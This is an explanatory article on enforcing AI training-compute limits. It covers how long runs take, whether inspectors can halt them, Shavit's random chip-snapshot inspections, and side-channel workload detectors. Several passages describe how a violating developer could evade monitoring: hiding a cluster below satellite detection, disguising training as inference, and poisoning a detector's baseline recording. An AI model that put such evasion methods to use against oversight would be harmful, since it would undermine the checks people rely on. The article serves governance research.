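# Enforcing limits on AI training compute when runs are short or long

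## How long training runs take and how much time that leaves to stop one

A limit on training compute is a rule about how much calculation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some proposals forbid training above a set amount, while others allow it but require a report, a licence or an inspection. Regulators are interested in compute because outsiders have a better chance of measuring it than any other ingredient of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset and leave little trace, but the largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which somebody has to buy, house, power and cool.

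A limit on training compute can prevent a model from being created only while the model is still in training. Training produces a file that can be copied, so an authority that arrives the day after training ends can fine the developer or try to seize every copy, but the rule has already failed at its main purpose. Whether a limit works therefore depends a good deal on how long training takes compared with how long someone needs to notice and stop it. Training time for the same model can vary by a factor of thirty, depending on how many chips the developer uses.

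### From chips to days

A training run is a long, continuous series of small updates to a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest, and during it the model learns from a large body of data. One or more reinforcement learning (RL) runs follow, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a run can resume from one if something breaks.

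The size of a run is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication on a chip. The speed of a chip is its number of FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as a unit for counting computing capacity, can reach about 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. No large run keeps its chips at that peak, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. The length of a run follows directly:

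duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in some laws, takes about 181 days on 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. At that rate the cluster performs 6.4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and needs 15.6 million seconds. Using more chips shortens the run in proportion.

The length of a run matters relative to the authority's response time, which is the total time it takes to detect a violation, decide what to do and halt the run. Suppose, for illustration, that the response time is 30 days from the first update.

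| Chips | Length of a 10^26 FLOP run | Situation after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 181 days | 17% done, 151 days still to go |
| 100,000 | 29 days | finished about a day earlier |
| 500,000 | 6 days | finished more than three weeks earlier |

A cluster of about 96,000 chips takes 30 days to finish the run, so a developer with a larger cluster can finish before a 30-day response arrives. With 500,000 chips, a developer can complete about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The most computing a violator can finish is the speed of its cluster multiplied by the response time, so halving the response time lowers that maximum as much as halving the number of chips.

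The formula roughly matches real runs. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public table of training times, which lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 89 days. Its article *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says the same run used around 16,000 chips for around two months. The formula gives 69 days at 40% utilisation, and 89 days would imply a utilisation of about 31%. An inspector who knew the chip count and the total FLOP could therefore have misjudged the end date by a few weeks, which is a serious error if responding also takes a few weeks.

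The 100,000-chip row is realistic. According to the table from Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, an average of 10^26 FLOP every 26 days. Lower numerical precision can shorten runs further. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) lists the H100's peak speed as 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer who can train at 8-bit precision without losing utilisation halves every duration in the table above.

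### How long developers choose to train

Training runs have mostly been getting longer, which gives the authority more time to stop one. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out, and found that training time grew by about 1.4x a year (90% confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x), doubling roughly every two years. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and more and better chips account for the rest.

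The very largest runs fit this picture less well. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 95. Later runs took about as long as GPT-4, with 100 days for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3. Compute grew about seventeenfold between GPT-4 and Grok 3, entirely because of faster clusters. A handful of runs can't overturn a regression on 38 runs, but these are the ones a compute limit would be meant to restrict, and their developers had evidently settled on about three months.

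There is also an economic reason to expect run length to level off. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by some date T and has to choose a starting date S. Starting early gives more days of computing. Starting late gives better chips and better algorithms, since in the simplest version the developer buys its hardware and settles its training recipe on the day it starts. If the amount of effective training that a dollar buys per day grows at a continuous yearly rate g, the total by the deadline is proportional to

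e^(gS) × (T − S)

The derivative of this with respect to S is zero when g × (T − S) = 1, so the best run length, T − S, is 1/g. Starting a month sooner adds a month of computing but commits the entire run to technology that is a month older. When the run is short, the extra month is a large fraction of the total, so the gain outweighs the loss. At length 1/g the two cancel, and any longer run would lose to a competitor's run that started later and ended on the same day.

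To estimate the ceiling on run length, Epoch AI assumed that algorithmic progress of 3x a year cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year. These factors multiply, so their continuous rates add: g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 a year. The ceiling is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, though uncertainty in both trends means it could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch's median estimate is that actual run lengths will reach the ceiling in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. (If run lengths grow 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days, they reach it in spring 2028.) After that, developers who want more compute have to get it from faster clusters, and the time the authority has to stop a run no longer grows.

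The figure of 8.6 months depends heavily on which factors are assumed to grow. With improving hardware alone, Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years. Adding the slower algorithmic progress they assumed in 2022 reduced this to 1.2 years, and adding rising budgets, which give a developer another reason to wait, reduced it to 6.5 months. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer keeps adding chips to the run as its budget grows. This removes most of the reason to wait for a bigger budget and raises the estimate to 10.2 months. Epoch's later estimate leaves budgets out for the same reason.

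Algorithmic progress is the important variable for enforcement. If it ran at 6x a year, the top of Epoch's interval, g would be ln 6 + ln 1.35 = 2.09 and the ceiling would drop to about 5.7 months. There are signs that progress is speeding up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. The estimate covers only one company and doesn't translate cleanly into Epoch's measure, but if it is read loosely as a doubling of the exponential growth rate, from 3x to 9x a year, the ceiling would be 4.8 months.

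Faster research also shortens runs more directly, and this effect is larger. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, a model that took 181 days to train on 16,000 chips takes about 60 days on the same chips a year later, and 20 days the year after. At 6x a year, it takes 30 days after one year. Even if the violator bought no more chips, an authority that still needs 30 days to respond would then see its spare time fall from five months to zero.

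Critics of the ceiling mostly question its mechanism. Chips don't improve smoothly. A new generation arrives every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks will generally find the same chips on sale. Chips also outlast the run. A company that trains for one month on 100,000 of them can use the cluster for other work afterwards, but the model counts the whole purchase price as a cost of that one run, which makes short runs look more expensive than they are. Sevilla and colleagues concede that developers who rent chips have every reason to wait and then train very briefly on a great many of them. Developers have also often trained on chips two or three years old, which they would be unlikely to do if they were timing runs to get the best hardware. They seem instead to weigh how much the model is still improving against the disadvantages of releasing it late.

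Despite the criticism, the data still fit the ceiling fairly well. The longest language-model run in Epoch AI's table is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. Two systems trained for longer than 8.6 months, OpenAI Five at 296 days and DreamerV3 at 272, but both learned by playing games and neither used as much as 10^23 FLOP. So a regulator can reasonably plan on no large run lasting much more than nine months, whatever the reason for the limit.

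Training slowly on a small cluster is a poor way for a violator to escape notice, because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in the 8.6 months available takes about 11,000 H100s, whereas with 1,000 it would take almost eight years.

The ceiling doesn't prevent short runs, though. In the same model, a developer who trains for half the best length still gets 82% of the effective compute from the same chips, and one who trains for three months gets about two thirds. The loss becomes severe only at one month, when the developer gets 28%. These figures overstate how much a developer loses by training for less time, since they too assume that the chips are worthless once the run ends.

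### How short a run can be

A violator with enough money would use more chips for less time. They can share the work within each step of training, but the steps must still happen in order, which eventually limits how much extra chips can shorten a run. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Within an update, the data must pass through the model's layers in order and then back again.

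A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least about four and a half hours, based on figures from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. They put the minimum time for one matrix multiplication, including the chip's overhead and communication with other chips, at about 9 microseconds. They also assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers, 4 million tokens (word fragments) of data per update, and the common rule of thumb of training on about 20 tokens per weight. Under that rule, a run of this size trains a model with about 0.9 trillion weights on 18 trillion tokens, in about 4.6 million updates. Each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds because it involves at least 400 multiplications in sequence, two per block in each of the forward and backward passes.

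No cluster could do this at a sensible cost. Well before the sequence of steps becomes the obstacle, the chips start to spend more time moving data than calculating, and utilisation falls. In the simulations by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a three-month run on H100s reaches that point at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Their simplified equations make the largest run that fits in a given time grow with the square of that time. The reason is that a bigger model needs more work per token and also more tokens, while only the work per token divides easily among chips. Cutting the time tenfold therefore cuts the largest run a hundredfold. One can turn the relation around to get the shortest duration for a run of a given size:

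| Size of run | Shortest run at good utilisation (H100s) | Absolute minimum from delays between steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 6 days | about 5 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 20 days | about 14 hours |
| 10^28 FLOP | about 65 days | about 2 days |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their equation-based limits could be off by one or two orders of magnitude in FLOP, or a factor of between three and ten in time. Still, the six-day run on 500,000 chips is almost exactly at the point where efficiency would begin to fall, so it is close to the shortest run of 10^26 FLOP that a cost-conscious developer would attempt on this hardware. A developer who cared more about secrecy than cost could finish sooner.

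At 10^26 FLOP, then, technical limits on training speed don't help an authority that needs 30 days to respond. But a run of 10^28 FLOP on H100s would take two months even with unlimited money for chips, unless its developer accepted a good deal of waste. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* says that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data-centre campuses companies were discussing for 2030 would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Developers may therefore be unable to speed up the largest runs of the next few years.

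It would be unwise for a treaty to rely on large training runs being slow, because that assumes the engineers working to speed them up will fail. If developers can feed the model more data per update without losing efficiency, they need fewer updates, which raises the limit on how large a run they can efficiently finish in a given time. Epoch AI recalculated this limit for a three-month run using a more aggressive estimate of how data per update can grow with total training data, from a paper published only days earlier, and it rose from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Better connections between chips would also raise the limit. In one simulation by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, linking all the H100s at the speed Nvidia's NVLink provides within a single server raised it twentyfold.

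### What remains after a halt

Halting a run on day 30 has so far counted as a success for the authority. On 16,000 chips, the run would be 17% done, and the forbidden model wouldn't exist. But the run's checkpoints would still exist, and they are valuable in two ways.

A stopped training run can be resumed, even on different hardware. Sevilla and colleagues mention that a developer can save a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the internal state of the training algorithm, and continue on other chips. This lets companies pause voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026 according to Fortune (2026), and lose little besides time. It also lets a violator continue a run that an authority has stopped. The run that had 151 days to go on 16,000 chips would have 24 days to go if somebody moved the checkpoint to a cluster of 100,000. The checkpoint is easy to carry. At two bytes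 per weight, a model with 0.9 trillion weights takes up about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the training algorithm's state needs a few more drives. An authority that switches off the chips but leaves the files behind may therefore have to find and stop the run again, with less time than before.

The checkpoint is also a model in its own right, and possibly a good one, because training has diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, based on earlier measurements of language models, that the reducible loss (the part of a model's prediction error that more training could remove) falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute. A model trained with half the compute would then have a reducible loss only 12% higher than the full model's, because 2^(1/6) is about 1.12. With 17% of the compute, it would be about 35% higher.

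The loss from halting a training run may be easier to understand as a delay. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, a violator halted halfway through a run can make up the missing compute by waiting about seven and a half months for better methods. If it is halted 17% of the way through, the wait is about 20 months. An early halt therefore delays a violator much longer than a late one.

A real checkpoint would probably be somewhat worse than this. The relation describes finished runs, in which the developer chose the size of the model to suit the compute available. A halted run leaves a model that is too large for the data it has seen. Developers also tend to make the updates smaller towards the end of a run, and a halted model misses the improvement this brings. A little more training on a modest cluster would fix this second problem. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do.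 Some abilities may appear late in training, in which case a halt at 50% would prevent more than the 12% suggests, but a regulator cannot know beforehand which abilities those are.

All this suggests judging a response time by how much training it prevents, rather than as a deadline that the authority either meets or misses. "Halting" a run must also include taking custody of its checkpoints. Verifying that someone has deleted every copy of a file is far harder than verifying that a data centre is idle.

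### Reinforcement learning runs

The estimates above fit pretraining best. RL runs start from an existing model and can make it much more capable, so an authority that watches only for large pretraining runs could miss an important part of training.

How long RL stages last depends first on how much of the compute they take. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured the best share for very small models. It fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance after RL from its size, the amount of pretraining data and the RL compute, then used the formula to find the best split of a fixed compute budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% of the total in models with 50 million weights to about 28% in models with 680 million. A model from a 10^26 FLOP run would be more than a thousand times larger, and it's unknown whether the share keeps rising, levels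 off or falls by that size.

If RL uses 28% of a 10^26 FLOP budget, it would last 51 days on 16,000 chips, 8 days on 100,000 and less than 2 days on 500,000. It would probably take longer, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be rewarded, and chips tend to sit idle while the slowest attempts finish, so utilisation is likely to be below 40%. An RL run can also last most of a year if its developer wants it to, as OpenAI Five's did at 296 days.

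RL runs can also be very small. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports four runs that trained models with 4 billion or 9 billion weights to manage their memory during long programming tasks. Each run made 200 updates on six chips and took between 19.6 and 23.6 hours. Even if the chips were H100s running at full speed throughout, 140 chip-hours would come to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 200,000 times less than 10^26. These were academic runs on small models, so they don't show how long RL runs take at OpenAI or Anthropic. But they do show that a developer who already has the starting model can do useful further training that is short enough, and uses little enough compute, to escape any compute limit that anyone would seriously propose. This makes it more important to catch the pretraining run, and it makes a stolen or half-finished checkpoint more useful than its loss would suggest.

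Firm figures for recent frontier runs are scarce. Epoch AI's table ends in July 2025, and its only entries for language models from that year are Grok 3, at 90 days, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, at 133 days with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. The table gives a single training time for each model, without separating pretraining from RL. The durations in this section therefore rest on runs from 2025 and earlier, on arithmetic, and on the assumption that developers haven't changed their habits since. That assumption could easily be wrong because their clusters have become much larger, and if it is, runs of a given size are probably shorter now.

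Even the start date of a run is usually private. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, WPXI reported. This was unusually open for the industry, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training began. The objection was about public relations, but it applies more strongly to enforcement. The 30 days in the table above run from the first update, so an authority that doesn't know when that update took place can't tell how many of those days have already passed.

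## Random chip inspections: Shavit's 2023 scheme

An authority that doesn't know when a run began can still look for traces of it on the chips, since a large run has to occupy thousands of them for days or months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could do this by examining a small random sample. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) He designed the scheme for governments checking companies on their own territory and for countries checking each other under a treaty. In both cases he assumed that chip owners would break the rule only if they could still appear to comply. He presented the scheme as a high-level design with open problems, several of which remain unsolved. Its central arithmetic doesn't depend on how they are solved, and it is directly relevant to whether long runs are easier to stop than short ones.

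### From a snapshot to a violation

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights. Under the scheme, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, briefly freezes the chip at random moments, copies its piece of the weights to the owner's storage and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of digits that acts as a fingerprint for a file. Anyone with the original file can recompute the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it or, in practice, find a second file with the same hash. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

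The owner keeps a transcript of each run: the training settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints saved at intervals. It gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which reveal nothing about the model but would no longer match if the owner later changed the transcript.

In every monitoring period, the inspectors draw chips at random from a directory of chip owners. They visit the data centre or have the owner send the chips to a neutral site. For each chip, they check the serial number (which also confirms that the owner hasn't secretly sold it), look for signs of physical tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner must supply a transcript that accounts for each hash. A refusal counts as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

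The inspectors must still check that the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they repeat only a few stretches between neighbouring checkpoints. If the transcript is genuine, each repetition ends very close to the next checkpoint, but not exactly on it because the hardware introduces small random errors. The repetitions run on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. The inspectors learn whether the transcript passed and whether the run broke the rules, but never see the data or the weights.

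A single snapshot can be evidence of a forbidden run because the numbers in it depend on all the training up to that moment. To pass the run off as a permitted one, the owner has to invent a different training history that leads to the same numbers. Shavit thinks this is plausibly very hard, but nobody has proved it. He suggests making it harder by having the owner log a hash of its data and settings on the chips before the first update, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will record. This would probably also record when every honest run started. He sees no obvious way to log the data in advance for an RL run whose data don't exist until the model produces them.

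An owner could also disguise one long run by reporting it as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. RL complicates this rule too, because it starts from an existing model by design. Inspectors would have to link the RL transcript to that of the earlier stage and add up the FLOP.

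### How many chips to inspect

The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in the run and holds a snapshot from it. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips they must inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

- s is the number of chips inspected per monitoring period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
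- H is the size of the run in FLOP
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the owner has
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days

H ÷ (a × T × C) is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. The term with e is the chance that a chip has logged at least one snapshot in a monitoring period. Their product is the chance that one random inspection finds evidence. The ratio of logarithms is the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that all of them miss to 1 − p, and the last factor spreads these inspections over the run's monitoring periods.

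Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s does a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Shavit assumes 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, a snapshot every ten days on average and a monitoring period of 30 days. The run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total, to finish in 30 days. Each of these chips has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot by then, so inspecting a randomly chosen chip has a 3.6% chance of finding evidence. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to examine 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year, which is less than 1% of the owner's chips.

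The number of inspections depends mostly on the size of the run. By Shavit's figures, catching a run as small as GPT-3's would take 24,300 inspections a year at the same owner, while a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would take 60. When the run uses a small share of the chips, inspectors need to make about 2.4 inspections for every forbidden run that the owner's entire stock of chips could complete in a monitoring period. In this example, the stock could complete 26 such runs in a month, and 26 × 2.4 is about 62.

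Shavit also assumes that the chips run at full speed. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, the violator would need about 9,500 chips instead of 3,800, and 25 inspections a month would be enough. A violator that trained with 8-bit numbers could avoid some of this increase in chips, and more inspections would then be needed.

### Stretching the run

The length of the run, T, doesn't appear in the approximation, so a violator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. With a tenth of the chips, inspectors draw on average a tenth as many of them in each round, but the run lasts ten times as long and goes through ten times as many rounds. The two effects almost cancel.

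Shavit tested this for runs that occupy up to 20% of the owner's chips, stretching them up to a hundredfold, and found that the probability of detection always fell by less than 5%. In the most favourable case for the violator, the run occupies 20% of the chips and every chip holds a snapshot. An inspector then needs 10.3 inspections for a 90% chance of catching the run, because 0.8^10.3 is 0.1. If the run is stretched to k times its length, there are k times as many inspections, each with a 20%/k chance of success. As k grows, the chance that all of them miss approaches e^(−0.2 × 10.3), or 12.7%, so the chance of detection never drops below about 87%. In the example with 3.8% of the chips, it never drops below 89.5%. Spreading that run over a whole year on 314 chips would raise the required number of inspections from about 760 a year to 771.

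Using more chips for less time doesn't help the violator avoid detection either. Each chip is less likely to log a snapshot, but more chips are involved, and Shavit proves that the second effect is always larger. Suppose the owner puts all 100,000 chips on the run and finishes in 27 hours. Only about 11% of the chips will have logged a snapshot, but inspecting 63 chips afterwards would still have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that had. Inspectors could therefore easily prove that the run took place, but they would have almost no chance of stopping it.

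The length of a run has little effect on whether inspectors find it, because the violator's training speed and the rate at which inspectors hit one of its chips are both proportional to the number of chips in the run. On average, the violator therefore completes about the same amount of training before the first hit, however long the run lasts. But a longer run has more days left after that hit, which makes a great difference to what inspectors can do about it.

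The table below applies this to a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the same owner under a limit of 10^25. The inspectors examine 63 chips a month, spread evenly, and only snapshots from the second half of the run count as evidence. The dates are medians.

| Chips used | Length of run | First hit if every chip holds fresh evidence | First hit with one snapshot per chip every ten days | Days left in the latter case |
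|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,200 | 6 days | day 4 | about 2 days after the end | none |
| 3,820 | 60 days | day 39 | day 47 | 13 |
| 955 | 240 days | day 155 | day 164 | 76 |

If every chip held fresh evidence, the hit would come a little under two thirds of the way through in all three cases. Infrequent snapshots make short runs harder to catch in time, because many chips have not yet recorded any evidence. The firmware could take snapshots more often, but training keeps thousands of chips in step, so freezing one may delay all the others.

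An authority that needs another 30 days after the hit to decide and act would stop only the 240-day run, because the 60-day run would end before the authority was ready.

### Catching a run before it ends

Shavit's formal guarantee is weaker than the table may suggest. It covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, and it allows detection to come as late as one monitoring period after the run ends, when the forbidden model already exists.

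The factor of two arises because the first H of training isn't forbidden. An owner whose chip holds a snapshot from that part of the run can hand over a true transcript and claim it meant to stop there. A run that goes only slightly over the threshold has hardly any time to leave incriminating snapshots. Shavit argues that missing a violation of less than a factor of two may not matter much, since models improve slowly with additional compute. An authority that disagrees can set the inspectors' target at half the legal limit.

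To catch runs earlier, Shavit proposes lowering the target further and inspecting chips on a rolling basis. Halving the target doubles the number of inspections. With a legal limit of about 10^25 FLOP, the 760 inspections a year in the example guarantee 90% detection only for runs that reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Covering runs that reach the limit takes about 1,530 inspections a year, and covering those that reach half the limit takes about 3,070, which is still only 3% of the owner's chips.

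Even then, the evidence may arrive up to a monitoring period late, so that period has to be shorter too. Equation 1 gives about 1,440 inspections a year for weekly rounds at the same snapshot rate, instead of 760. If the firmware took snapshots about four times as often, 760 would be enough. Inspectors' time is therefore not the main obstacle to faster detection under this scheme.

Lowering the target also creates a legal problem. A snapshot from a run that has passed a quarter of the limit does not prove a violation, because many lawful runs also get that far. The authority does learn from it that the run exists and where it is, and inspectors can return to the same chips a week later. But to halt the run at that point, the authority would need a rule requiring owners to declare the planned size of each run in advance, so that an undeclared run is a violation from the start.

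### Inspectors for the world's chips

Several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run, and an inspector who audited only one owner would find a much smaller part of it. Shavit therefore proposes treating all owners as one. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could then monitor the whole world for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Checking them would take 232,000 inspections a year, and each inspector would do 1,000. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

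The world has since passed 10 million chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI counts of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Shavit's method gives about 156 inspectors if these chips are as fast as H100s on average, and about 470 if they are three times as fast. So the estimate holds up well if an inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year. Catching runs by the time they reach half the limit would require four times as many inspectors, while a limit of 10^26 FLOP would require a tenth as many. The number needed would also grow over time, because the limit would have to fall as algorithms improve.

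It is much less certain that inspectors could draw a random sample of the world's chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days needs 3,800 H100s at full speed, or 9,500 at 40% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a data centre once it reaches about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A violator could complete the run on a hidden cluster just below that size, and no number of inspections elsewhere would reveal it.

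### What engineers can build now

The directory and the inspection visits need little new technology, at least for chips that have yet to be made. But nobody has yet shown that snapshot-logging firmware, or a check on transcripts, can withstand a determined owner with physical control of the chips. Much of the experimental work in 2026 has instead focused on how inspectors can measure a chip's activity from outside.

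Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because TSMC makes almost all of the advanced ones and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only three include rerunning declared work, which Shavit's transcript check requires.

For the firmware, the scheme needs secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that Nvidia, Huawei and Google, among others, have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a set of security features that includes secure boot. They expect owners to be able to hack the current versions. They also describe six layers of verification and conclude that, until much more research is done,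 owners could probably get around all the layers that depend on technology. The three layers that depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence) could start soonest, though their effectiveness is unclear. These layers have an advantage for short runs because an employee may know about a run before it begins, when there is nothing on the chips to find.

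The transcript check repeats selected stretches of training, a method Jia, Yaghini and colleagues devised in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) so that developers could prove ownership of a model. Other researchers then found ways to forge such proofs with little compute. Shavit's version has to withstand a harder attack, because his violator knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) credits him with defining this problem but not solving it, and shows that having owners commit to the order of their data beforehand rules out some known forgeries. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues still listed both the compute these proofs need for large models and their resistance to forgery as unsolved problems.

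Record-keeping is easier. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that trains a model on request and issues a signed record with hashes of the inputs and results. So far the prototype handles only small tasks with tables and images. It carries out the training itself, whereas Shavit's inspectors have to deal with an owner that runs its own data centre.

Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it was training a model or doing something else, such as running a climate simulation, so he expected to have to exempt some chips from logging. Sensors could help distinguish these uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95% accuracy at recognising training from power use, network traffic and similar measurements, but only where the owner cooperates. It notes that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

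Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, ran a test of this kind. They clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings while it worked with 17 language models and on 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy. Training was recognisable mainly by the moment when the chip updates the weights. They also tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. The fourth mixed small updates to a few added weights into a stream of ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the update itself raised this to at least 98%.

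The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a violator using them would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips. This gives the authority more time even when the disguise works.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe with a detector that learned only the permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. Over a day of recordings in which short bursts of training alternated with inference, the detector caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Detection takes weeks with Shavit's method, but with sensors like these, nearly all of the response time would go into deciding what to do and halting the run.

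That result comes from one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson didn't test an owner that tuned its disguise to the detector. He did find a simple way for an owner to sabotage the detector, which is to slip some training into the recording of permitted work that inspectors use to set the alarm threshold. The detector then tolerates training. Adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording made it miss one kind of hidden training completely, without any unusual alarms to warn the inspectors.

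Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, detectors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and wait for alarms from thousands of chips at once, which a large run would trigger. But they couldn't save money by fitting probes to a small sample of chips, because the owner would see which chips had them and train on the rest. Shavit's sampling works because the evidence is already on the chips when the owner learns which ones the inspectors have chosen.

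Other researchers would apply random sampling to a data centre's connections with the outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify several kinds of AI agreement. One of its proposals is a "digital perimeter" that keeps a tamper-proof record of a cluster's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that could do this by hashing everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

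Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. It is meant to stop the owner from secretly sending a run's results, including any checkpoints, out over the network. It wouldn't stop a forbidden run inside the data centre, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a hard drive.

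## Reporting deadlines in American and European law

An inspector who finds an unfinished run that is still below the limit can do little unless the owner was supposed to declare it beforehand. Several laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union (EU) have asked for such declarations. The laws in force don't limit how much compute a developer may use, but legislators who wanted a limit would probably add it to the existing reporting rules and keep their deadlines.

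How early a report can arrive depends on what triggers the duty to report. If the duty begins when a developer makes a plan, the report can arrive before training starts, however short the run is. If it begins when training passes a FLOP threshold, the report can't arrive until then, and a run that stops just above the threshold is already ending.

### Two American thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or had shown they intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are, roughly, large general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to report any ongoing or planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of tests for dangerous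 abilities. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences.

The order also had a threshold for hardware. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Such a cluster at full speed reaches the model threshold in

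10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days.

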